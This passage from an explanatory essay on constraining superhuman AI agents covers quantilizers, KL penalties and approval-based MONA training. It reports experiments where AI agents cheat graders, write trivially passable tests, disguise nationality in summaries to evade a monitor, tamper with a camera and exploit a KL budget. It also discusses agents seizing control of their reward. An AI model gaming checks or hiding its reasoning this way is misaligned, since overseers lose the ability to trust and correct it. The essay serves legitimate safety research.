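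The argument comes from a problem in which a gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. Mathematicians had proved that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who can see all the prizes in advance. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that an agent choosing its favourite acceptable option is like a gambler taking the first acceptable prize, with the agent's preferences deciding the order in which the prizes appear.

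The principal can often do much better than half. Suppose the agent finds ten options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal. The best of the ten is worth 0.909 on average. If the principal accepts only options worth at least 0.787, at least one of the ten passes 90.9% of the time. Even if the accepted option is always only just good enough, the principal gets 0.909 × 0.787, or 0.715, on average, which is 79% of the attainable value. The table compares different minimums for a hostile agent, which always proposes the worst acceptable option, and an indifferent agent, which proposes an acceptable option at random.

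| Minimum quality | Chance that something passes | Average value with a hostile agent | Average value with an indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.787 | 91% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A very strict minimum usually leaves the principal with nothing, while having no minimum makes delegation nearly worthless if the agent is hostile. Between these extremes, a principal who sets the minimum somewhat too low still does fairly well.

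Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove a stronger guarantee, about 63%, when the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. A principal who can also see how much the agent likes each proposal can raise this to nearly 75% when there are many options, by demanding higher quality from proposals the agent likes more. Later researchers extended the model to agents that choose several options at once. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on this research, the principal can still secure a fixed share of the attainable value if every part of a permitted combination is also permitted.

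This is strong evidence against premise 3. The minimum limits results, so the principal can set it without having thought of any options. An unanticipated solution can meet it as easily as a familiar one.

The principal has to know how many options the agent examines. A minimum of 0.787 is suitable for ten options, but if the agent examines only one, that option falls below the minimum 79% of the time. If it examines a thousand, the best is worth about 0.999, but a hostile agent can propose one worth barely more than 0.787. Principals may find it hard to judge how thoroughly a superhuman agent has searched.

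A more serious problem is that the principal has to measure quality correctly, including every side effect. Suppose one option in a thousand scores well but does serious harm that the test misses. A search through ten options has about a 1% chance of including such an option, while a search through 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The principal will receive it if the agent prefers it, or if it scores highest and the agent looks for high scores. A minimum quality that is adequate for a weak agent may therefore be dangerous with a stronger one.

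### Options the principal has never heard of

In the discretion model, headquarters knows which investments are possible but not which one is right. But a superhuman agent may know of options that its principal has never heard of. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies this situation.

A principal can limit such an agent by listing what it may do or what it may not do. If the principal knows every option, the two lists are equivalent. Otherwise, a list of forbidden actions leaves the agent free to take any action the principal hasn't thought of, and the agent has no reason to mention it. The fusion team had this problem when its controller used coils that nobody had thought to forbid. A list of permitted actions avoids such surprises, but it excludes every option the principal doesn't know about unless the agent reveals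 it.

Auster and Pavoni show that a biased agent can exploit the list of permitted actions by choosing what to reveal. In the earlier example, the manager with a bias of 0.1 would face a ceiling of 0.9 if headquarters knew all the possible projects. Suppose headquarters doesn't know of any projects that cost between 817,000 and 983,000, and the manager doesn't reveal them. When headquarters decides whether to permit the project that costs 983,000, it knows that the manager would choose it over the one at 817,000 only if the right amount is above 800,000. In those cases, the right amount averages 900,000, which is 83,000 away from both projects, so headquarters expects to lose nothing by permitting the larger one.

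The manager gets permission for an extreme project by hiding the moderate ones. This raises the average loss from 0.0087 to 0.0095. With no limit at all the loss would be 0.0100, so hiding projects cancels about two thirds of the ceiling's benefit. The principal loses control even though it reasons correctly, which is an extreme case of real authority going to whoever controls the information.

The manager's trick fails if headquarters already knows of a project at exactly 900,000. Headquarters would then permit that project and nothing larger, and the manager would do best to reveal all the others. To protect themselves, principals need to know the moderate options close to where the limit should be, but not every option.

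Some evidence suggests that this happens among people. In a separate study, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. The less the investors knew about finance, the fewer products their advisers had offered them, and the more extreme those products seemed to them. The answers were self-reported, and other differences between the investors could explain the pattern. An AI agent that merely forgot some options would have no particular reason to forget the moderate ones, so it would behave this way only if it chose what to reveal for its own ends.

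A principal could also add a clause that lets the agent propose new options once it knows the situation, with the principal deciding on each proposal. The clause helps the principal if the agent reveals the same options at the start either way, because the proposals fill gaps in the list with useful actions. But an agent that can make proposals later has a reason to reveal less at the start. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the clause benefits headquarters only if headquarters already knows of a project within about 120,000 of the right ceiling. Otherwise the manager can hide so many projects that headquarters would do better to refuse all later proposals.

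## Keeping an agent close to what people would do

Someone had to write each of the limits described so far, whether as a ceiling, a minimum quality or a list of permitted actions. A principal can instead start from a *base policy*, a model of how trusted people would act, and let the agent improve on it without straying far from it. Nobody has to list the dangerous actions, as long as trusted people rarely take them. This is the most direct way to express "only foreseeable strategies" mathematically, so one can calculate how much the rule reduces the value of delegating.

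### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected value and keeps the best fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely people are to take each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value.

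*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best. A maximizer takes it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 best-looking apples and gets the rotten one 1% of the time. Someone who picked at random from the whole heap would get it 0.1% of the time, so the quantilizer's risk is ten times as high.

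An action outside the best fraction *q* is never selected, and an action inside it becomes 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/*q* times the harm that people would do, or ten times when *q* is 0.1. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are among those that score best. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected value.

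The table assumes that the value of people's actions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last column covers the case where people make the highest-scoring move once in 10,000 times.

| Fraction *q* | Average gain over people, in standard deviations | Upper limit on expected harm, compared with people | Chance of picking the rare move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 1 times | 0.01% |
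| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10,000 times | 100% |

If people's plans are worth 100 on average with a standard deviation of 20, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 achieves 135. Reducing *q* to 0.01 raises that to 153, and 0.001 raises it to 167. Each tenfold cut in *q* adds less value than the one before but raises the limit on harm tenfold.

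A bell curve makes extraordinary plans very rare, which may be wrong for research or investment. A Pareto distribution with exponent 2 is a common alternative in which a few plans are worth far more than the rest. Under it, the best tenth of plans are worth 3.2 times the average, the best hundredth 10 times and the best thousandth 32 times. This makes a small *q* much more attractive, as people who accept premise 2 would expect, but the limit on harm still rises faster than the value as *q* shrinks.

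The best *q* depends on how much harm people do that the agent's measure of value leaves out. *When to use quantilization* gives the guarantee as the quantilizer's expected value minus 1/*q* times this hidden harm. In the bell-curve example, if people's plans do hidden harm worth 2 on average, the best *q* is about 18%, which guarantees an average of at least 118 after subtracting the harm. If the hidden harm averages only 0.02, the best *q* is about 0.3% and the guarantee rises to 154. A principal can therefore give the agent more freedom when the people it imitates are very safe.

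Choosing *q* this way requires knowing the hidden harm, which may consist mostly of disasters too rare to have shown up yet. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also says that lowering *q* will seem to keep improving performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The guarantee also assumes that actions have no hidden benefits. People may do useful things that the measure leaves out, such as warning a colleague about a fault, and a quantilizer that favours high scores may not do them. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, *When to use quantilization* concludes that only pure imitation has any guarantee. It adds that imitation can basically produce only a speed superintelligence, which is the kind of benefit the reply from speed and scale relies on.

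### Rare moves and long plans

AlphaGo's move 37 was about as rare as the move in the last column of the table, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would play it only 1% of the time, even if it correctly ranked the move as the best. It would play the move reliably only if *q* were lowered to 0.0001, but then a disastrous move that is just as rare and scores just as well would also become 10,000 times as likely as it is when people choose. The quantilizer can't distinguish between the two moves, because it uses only their scores and how often people make them.

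Long tasks make the problem worse. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as people would. MIRI therefore lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, and its algorithm is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation. But a limit on the whole sequence allows little departure from human behaviour at each step. If a 100-step plan may become at most 100 times as likely, each step may become only about 4.7% more likely on average, so the agent can improve on people substantially at a few steps or very slightly at all of them.

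The limit also applies to each task separately. If people cause a disaster once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may cause up to ten in a million. An agent that does 10 million tasks a year could then cause 100 disasters a year. People's record also covers only work at human speed. Before the Flash Crash of 2010, people had safely sold 75,000 contracts, but not in as little as 20 minutes.

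An old worry about agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the job for them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the base policy. This is less reassuring when the trusted people are programmers rather than accountants, because programmers build optimizers as part of their work.

### The KL penalty

Developers usually keep an agent close to a base policy with a penalty during training. KL divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities π lie from the base policy's probabilities τ:

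KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)),

where the sum runs over all actions *a* and the unit is the *nat*. An agent that always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability *p* has a divergence of ln(1/*p*). Playing a one-in-10,000 move for certain therefore costs 9.2 nats. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

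The best policy under this rule multiplies each action's base probability by *e* to the power of reward/β, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to compare any two outputs. Suppose the base policy gives a familiar move with reward 1 a 50% probability and a surprising move with reward 2 a 1 in 10,000 probability. With β = 0.5, the agent plays the familiar move about 680 times as often as the surprising one. With β = 0.1, it plays the surprising move about 4.4 times as often as the familiar one, and with β = 0.05, about 97,000 times as often.

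A quantilizer sets a hard limit on how much more likely an action can become than it was under the base policy, while the KL penalty subtracts from the reward as the agent departs from that policy. A high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any action that has nonzero probability under the base policy. That is an advantage if the reward measures what the principal wants, but the reward from a reward hack can also be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

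The order of the two policies in the formula also matters. If an agent spends 1% of its time on an action that people never take, and otherwise acts as they do, KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but KL(τ‖π) is only about 0.01 nats because it mainly penalises an agent for neglecting what people often do.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Programs that only imitated strong players were weaker than those players. For example, the best chess imitator of the time learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on an online server but was hundreds of rating points below them. The researchers added a short search that looked ahead for better moves while staying close to the imitator's move probabilities.

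In both chess and Go, the new program won more than 85% of its games against the imitator. It also predicted human moves more accurately, scoring 54.3% to the imitator's 53.2% for chess players and 58.5% to 57.8% for Go professionals. People look ahead too, so a little search made the program more like them. When the researchers let the program depart further from the imitator, its accuracy fell below the imitator's.

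This shows that an agent can become much stronger while staying human-like, but it doesn't show how much strength the agent gives up to stay that way. The opponent was a weak imitator, and a score of 85% corresponds to a lead of only about 300 Elo points. Jacob and colleagues didn't play their program against the strongest chess programs. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a later project with similar aims, notes that those programs are far beyond the best humans and make moves that even experts find inscrutable.

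A test in Diplomacy without negotiation came closer to a fair comparison. In games among a mixed group of programs, one with a weak penalty for departing from human play averaged 32.9% of the points, while a similar program without the penalty averaged 31.3%. Each score had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. The program without the penalty was also still tied to human play, because it searched only the 30 or so actions that were most likely under a model of human play.

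*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) has the same limitation. In three-player games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, agents trained to imitate people scored zero 71% of the time. Further training that kept the agents close to human play cut this to 0.3%, but the comparison was again with imitation.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides half of what is needed to measure the gap in chess. Even players rated above 3000 chose, in 99.7% of positions, one of the 16 moves that a model of human play ranked most likely. A program limited to those 16 moves could therefore copy the best human players almost perfectly. Measuring the gap also requires knowing how often the strongest program's move is outside the 16, and how many games the program would lose by giving up those moves. Matilda predicts human moves, and Carlson did not measure its playing strength.

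### Comparisons with free agents

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared free and human-like agents. They trained simulated drivers on about 60 years' worth of driving among copies of themselves. Drivers received +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Some also had a KL penalty that kept them close to a model of human driving. The researchers then tested each driver in traffic that replayed recorded human trips.

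| Driver | Human data | Trips completed safely | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Close to human driving | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Close to human driving | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Close to human driving | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Pure imitation | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With at least 30 minutes of human data, keeping the driving agents close to human behavior did not reduce overall performance and cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. Agents without this constraint sometimes drove through narrow gaps where the constrained agents waited. The unconstrained agents' strategy worked among copies of themselves but was less suited to human traffic.

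This result supports tight bounds in tasks like driving, where doing what others expect is part of doing the job well. It offers little evidence about tasks in which the best solution is one nobody expects, because the free drivers already completed 97% of their trips, which left an unexpected strategy little room to score higher. The recorded cars also couldn't react to the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues used the reverse form of the penalty, which does little to discourage rare actions that no human would take.

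Keeping an agent close to human behaviour sacrifices the least performance when many solutions are equally good, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) studied five games of this kind and found that the base policy determined which solution the programs settled on. Even a perfect opponent could gain almost nothing against them.

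The loss in performance was larger in an experiment on programming. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small language model on coding problems with a faulty grader. The model could supply its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if this function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. Without a KL penalty, training raised the share of correct solutions from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. With the penalty it never cheated, but it solved only 40.7%. The penalty eliminated almost two thirds of the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs.

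Zhao and colleagues did better by training the model under an instruction to act as a programmer, but penalising only changes in how it responded without that instruction. The model then solved 44.2% of the problems and cheated in 0.2% of its answers. A principal may therefore not have to accept all the drawbacks of the ordinary penalty, though the study tested only one small model and one kind of cheating.

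### How far and in which direction

The KL penalty limits how far an agent moves from the base policy, regardless of whether it moves towards good solutions or bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this criticism after finding that a stronger penalty increased safety but reduced exploration. Its own method, which holds back changes where the reward is unreliable, did better on a more trusted measure.

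Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and one of them is wrong. The training records look the same whether it is A or B. If training makes A rarer, it removes errors if A is wrong, but correct answers if B is wrong. No method that relies only on the grader and the agent's own probabilities, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The principal needs more information, such as an independent check of some of the accepted answers.

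Keeping a model close to its base policy can preserve cheating if the base policy already cheats. The model that Zhao and colleagues started from never cheated, so staying close to it removed the cheating. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty was making cheating rarer. A strong penalty for moving away from the base policy undid that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to the base policy's mix of correct answers and cheats.

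If the reward is trustworthy, the KL penalty hinders training and has little benefit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one that gives low scores to unfamiliar answers. Adding a KL penalty greatly improved training with the ordinary model but made training with the cautious one worse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers of recent language models sometimes omit the penalty.

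### When the imitator is unsure

The base policy is only a model of trusted people, and it may assign some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose people never do X, the model gives X a probability of 1%, and the agent does X 1% of the time. The agent matches the model exactly, and the model is very close to the people, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that a capable agent could exploit this gap however good the people are. They consider an ideal imitator that learns from a record of human actions. The argument has four steps:

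1. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the record. It gives shorter programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
2. Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The record can't distinguish the two programs, because the event isn't in it. If the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, however long the record is.
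4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of about one in a million. An agent can switch to that plan at a cost of about 14 nats. It pays once and can then follow the plan indefinitely.

The penalty depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, and a sum of rewards is very simple to describe. The result matters if the agent must do something terrible to get nearly maximal reward, such as taking control of the reward away from people, and is clever enough to find out how.

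More data barely helps, because some events stop being new but there are always others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly, in the long run more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. That function rises only from 3.3 bits to 5.3 between a thousand steps and a trillion. Waymo's trouble with closed freeways after 270 million miles is a practical example of new situations continuing to arise.

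A principal could set the agent's total budget below 14 nats. But move 37 alone would use 9.2 nats, so such a budget would allow only one move like it in the agent's lifetime. A budget small enough to be safe allows very few unanticipated solutions.

The ideal imitator is a mathematical construction that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues treat it as the limit of careful, open-minded prediction and worry that real systems will approach it as they improve.

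### A teacher who says nothing

They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model that was close to the best available at the time. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second program rewarded the agent according to how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

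With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

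An agent that is allowed to diverge by 10 nats from a model of people can always do something the model would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people than from the model of them. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

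Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent replies, even though their budget per word was smaller. A low average divergence per word therefore does not reliably indicate safety.

The experiment confirms that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would avoid, with only small deviations from what the imitator predicts. It does not confirm the whole theory. In the proof, the pattern is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas the teacher's silence in the experiment is simple whatever the reward. A silent teacher is also much less serious than a catastrophe. In addition, the researchers discarded one of their seven agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

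### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. Suppose three explanations remain plausible:

| Action | First explanation | Second | Third | Ordinary average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
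| Y | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 35% | 49% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent can always do X if its divergence from the ordinary average is allowed to grow by 3.9 nats each time, but no finite limit on divergence from the cautious imitator allows X. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves.

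The imitator asks less often as it learns. The sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite, so this probability can't stay above any fixed level forever, but it can fall slowly. For example, the result would allow an imitator that has asked about 6,600 times after a million steps and still asks 0.4% of the time. For an agent that works much faster than people, waiting for those answers could take up most of its time.

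Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of different models might approximate the set of plausible explanations, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the true explanation. All of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above used ordinary base policies.

Present-day imitators can also have the opposite fault, overconfidence. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that neural networks trained on expert movements became far too confident in situations unlike the demonstrations. The KL penalty then pulled agents hard towards bad guesses, so they learned slowly and performed worse. Performance improved with a base policy that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations. But according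 to the theorem, a more capable agent could exploit that uncertainty. An imitator with no relevant data and no way to ask for it either restricts the agent for no good reason or leaves it free where nobody knows what people would do.

Even if this method worked perfectly, it would limit what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could hold back superhuman intelligence, and say they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

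## Rewarding only steps whose purpose an overseer can see

A base policy discourages an agent from doing anything people rarely do, even if a person would see at once that it was a good idea. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed* agents, which rely on that person's judgement instead. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each option after thinking about it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

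An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer would think good, which may not be the best moves. It makes a move only if both it and the overseer think the move is good, so it can play no better than the weaker of the two. Christiano still expected approval-directed agents to capture the benefits of ordinary goal-seeking in most situations, and to fail more gently. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

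The ratings have to reflect how much worse one option is than another. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. But a detour around a sound bridge wastes only a few minutes. If the overseer rates it 0.995 in that case, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995, and the agent takes the detour.

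### The two training objectives

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Here *r* is the reward for a step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *A* is the overseer's approval of a step, given without seeing what the step led to.

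| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What training maximises at step *i*, on average | *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + ... until the task ends | *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ |
| Where foresight comes from | Rewards that arrive later | The overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be |
| What the agent gains by preparing a later trick | Whatever the trick earns | Nothing, unless the overseer approves of the preparation |

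If an ordinary agent does something odd on Monday and scores well on Friday, training makes the odd action more likely, whether or not anyone knows why it worked. Training rewards a MONA agent for Monday's action only if the overseer saw a reason for it on Monday. The agent may be able to predict that a trick would raise Friday's score, but training never rewarded it for acting on that prediction.

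The method works against *multi-step reward hacking* but not *single-step reward hacking*. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In the multi-step kind, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence rewards after the current step, but it still has an incentive to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is. They accept this because they think developers can usually detect and prevent single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones.

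The overseer approves steps during training, so approval doesn't slow the agent down afterwards. An overseer could spend a week evaluating one step, or commission a research project about it, and the trained agent would still work at full speed. This avoids the delays that Amdahl's law predicts when a person has to approve actions during the work. But it also means nobody stops the trained agent if it does something the overseer would have rejected.

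### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers scored the ordinary and MONA agents by the same rules, but the program's score also affected how the agent learned to write tests only in ordinary training.

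Correct tests earned up to 0.1, and a program that passed them all earned up to 1. Suppose the agent can write easy tests that its program always passes, or thorough tests that its program passes 60% of the time. With ordinary training, easy tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and thorough ones earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 on average, so the agent learns to write easy tests. With MONA, the test-writing step earns only the 0.1 for either kind, so the agent has no reason to prefer easy tests.

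This pattern held in ten training runs with each method. The ordinary agent learned to write tests so easy that a wrong program could pass them. The MONA agent had a lower measured score, but its programs did better on reliable tests it had not written.

The scoring ignored coverage, so it can't have taught the MONA agent to write varied tests. The agent presumably already had this habit and kept it because training didn't discourage it. MONA may therefore work less well with a model that starts with bad habits. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

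In the second experiment, the same model judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for matching that decision and −1 for not matching it, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

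The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to include nationality in its summaries in a disguised form. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced its performance, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

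In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still disguised the information. The model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Agents may therefore conceal their reasoning even when nobody has penalised them for revealing it.

The third experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected this. But the agent earned a point for each box, so it could score twice by interfering with the camera first. Ordinary training produced this behaviour, but MONA did not. An agent that always cheated also stopped cheating after further training with MONA.

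In a further experiment, two agents bid in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to make the agents collude, but the agents never did so consistently, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove multi-step hacks that nobody has detected. They can't show how much performance it gives up, because the researchers chose tasks in which the high-scoring strategy the overseer missed was a bad one. Measuring that loss would take a task with a good strategy that the overseer does not understand.

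### Six rules for approval

How much an agent can achieve depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six rules, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| The overseer asks | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would this step help me finish the task myself? | Plans the overseer could carry out | It loses good plans that are beyond the overseer |
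| Will this step be useful if the agent carries on? | Plans whose merit the overseer can see | The overseer misjudges a step |
| What does a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, expect? | Plans the forecaster understands | The forecaster predicts a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| How well do I score if I take over from here? | Steps that lead the overseer to a high score | The agent steers the overseer into completing a hack |
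| How well does the agent score in a simulator? | Nearly anything that works in the simulator | Most hacks return |
| How well did the agent score in reality? | Anything that works | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

The first two rules correspond to the two meanings of "predicted" in premise 3. Under the first rule, the overseer must be able to complete the plan, so the agent mostly adds speed and scale. Under the second, the overseer only has to see why a step helps, so the agent can learn a plan that nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second rule to be right in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

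They also tested something close to the fourth rule on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and its score became the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to consider nationality without mentioning it. Looking only one step ahead did not help, because the approval already included the later outcome.

Heath (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, 2026) tested approval from an imperfect overseer in the grid world. In the original data, which Heath rechecked, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent, which had ideal approval calculated from a known good solution, never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath instead trained two simple programs to estimate how likely a step was to belong to good behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the estimates as approval.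 His best agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result is weak evidence about both safety and performance. Heath trained his agent for 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as the original, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made his agent competent or led it to cheat.

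### How far ahead the agent may look

Developers can also let the agent learn from real rewards over the next few steps and use approval to cover everything after that. This differs from discounting, which only reduces the weight of distant rewards. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still has 12% of its weight, but with a five-step limit it has none. A one-step limit gives MONA, and a limit that covers the whole task gives ordinary training.

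In the grid world, agents with a longer horizon did the task more reliably but also cheated more often. The researchers added random errors to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With these errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, but even when the errors were large, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. When cheating took more steps, longer horizons were safe. In practice nobody knows how many steps the shortest way to cheat takes, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

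An agent that plans further ahead doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident, if the overseer approves that step for another reason. MONA therefore removes a reason to cheat but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't cheat.

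The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. If a whole business plan counts as one step, it can contain an elaborate hack that MONA doesn't prevent. The largest safe step is one that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that can't do unacceptable damage by itself. For a strongly superhuman agent, this step might be very small.

### What the method gives up

MONA excludes strategies that an overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA".

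The loss provably depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval for a step equals the result the best possible player would get from there, a MONA agent plays as well as possible. If it equals the result a human expert would get from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better by always choosing the step that would leave the expert best placed. MONA can therefore produce superhuman results even with a human standard of judgement, whereas pure imitation would only match the expert. Both proofs assume that the agent learns perfectly and that the overseer estimates these results without error, which no real overseer could do.

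In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could probably detect and correct reward hacks in time. They advised developers to increase monitoring first, except where a safety property was so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. That advice becomes less convincing as agents take on work in which one undetected hack could do serious harm.

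They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. An agent that loses reward when the monitor catches it may learn to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour. A MONA agent has no incentive to disguise the behaviour if the overseer sees no merit in disguising it. Shah and colleagues add that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, though short-sighted training greatly reduces the opportunities for reward hacking.

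### Ngo's objection

In 2020, before MONA existed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. To train AlphaGo, its developers needed only a program to determine who had won. He thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move. An ordinary trainer can also wait for the reply to an email before judging the email, while an overseer who gives approval has to judge it when the agent sends it.

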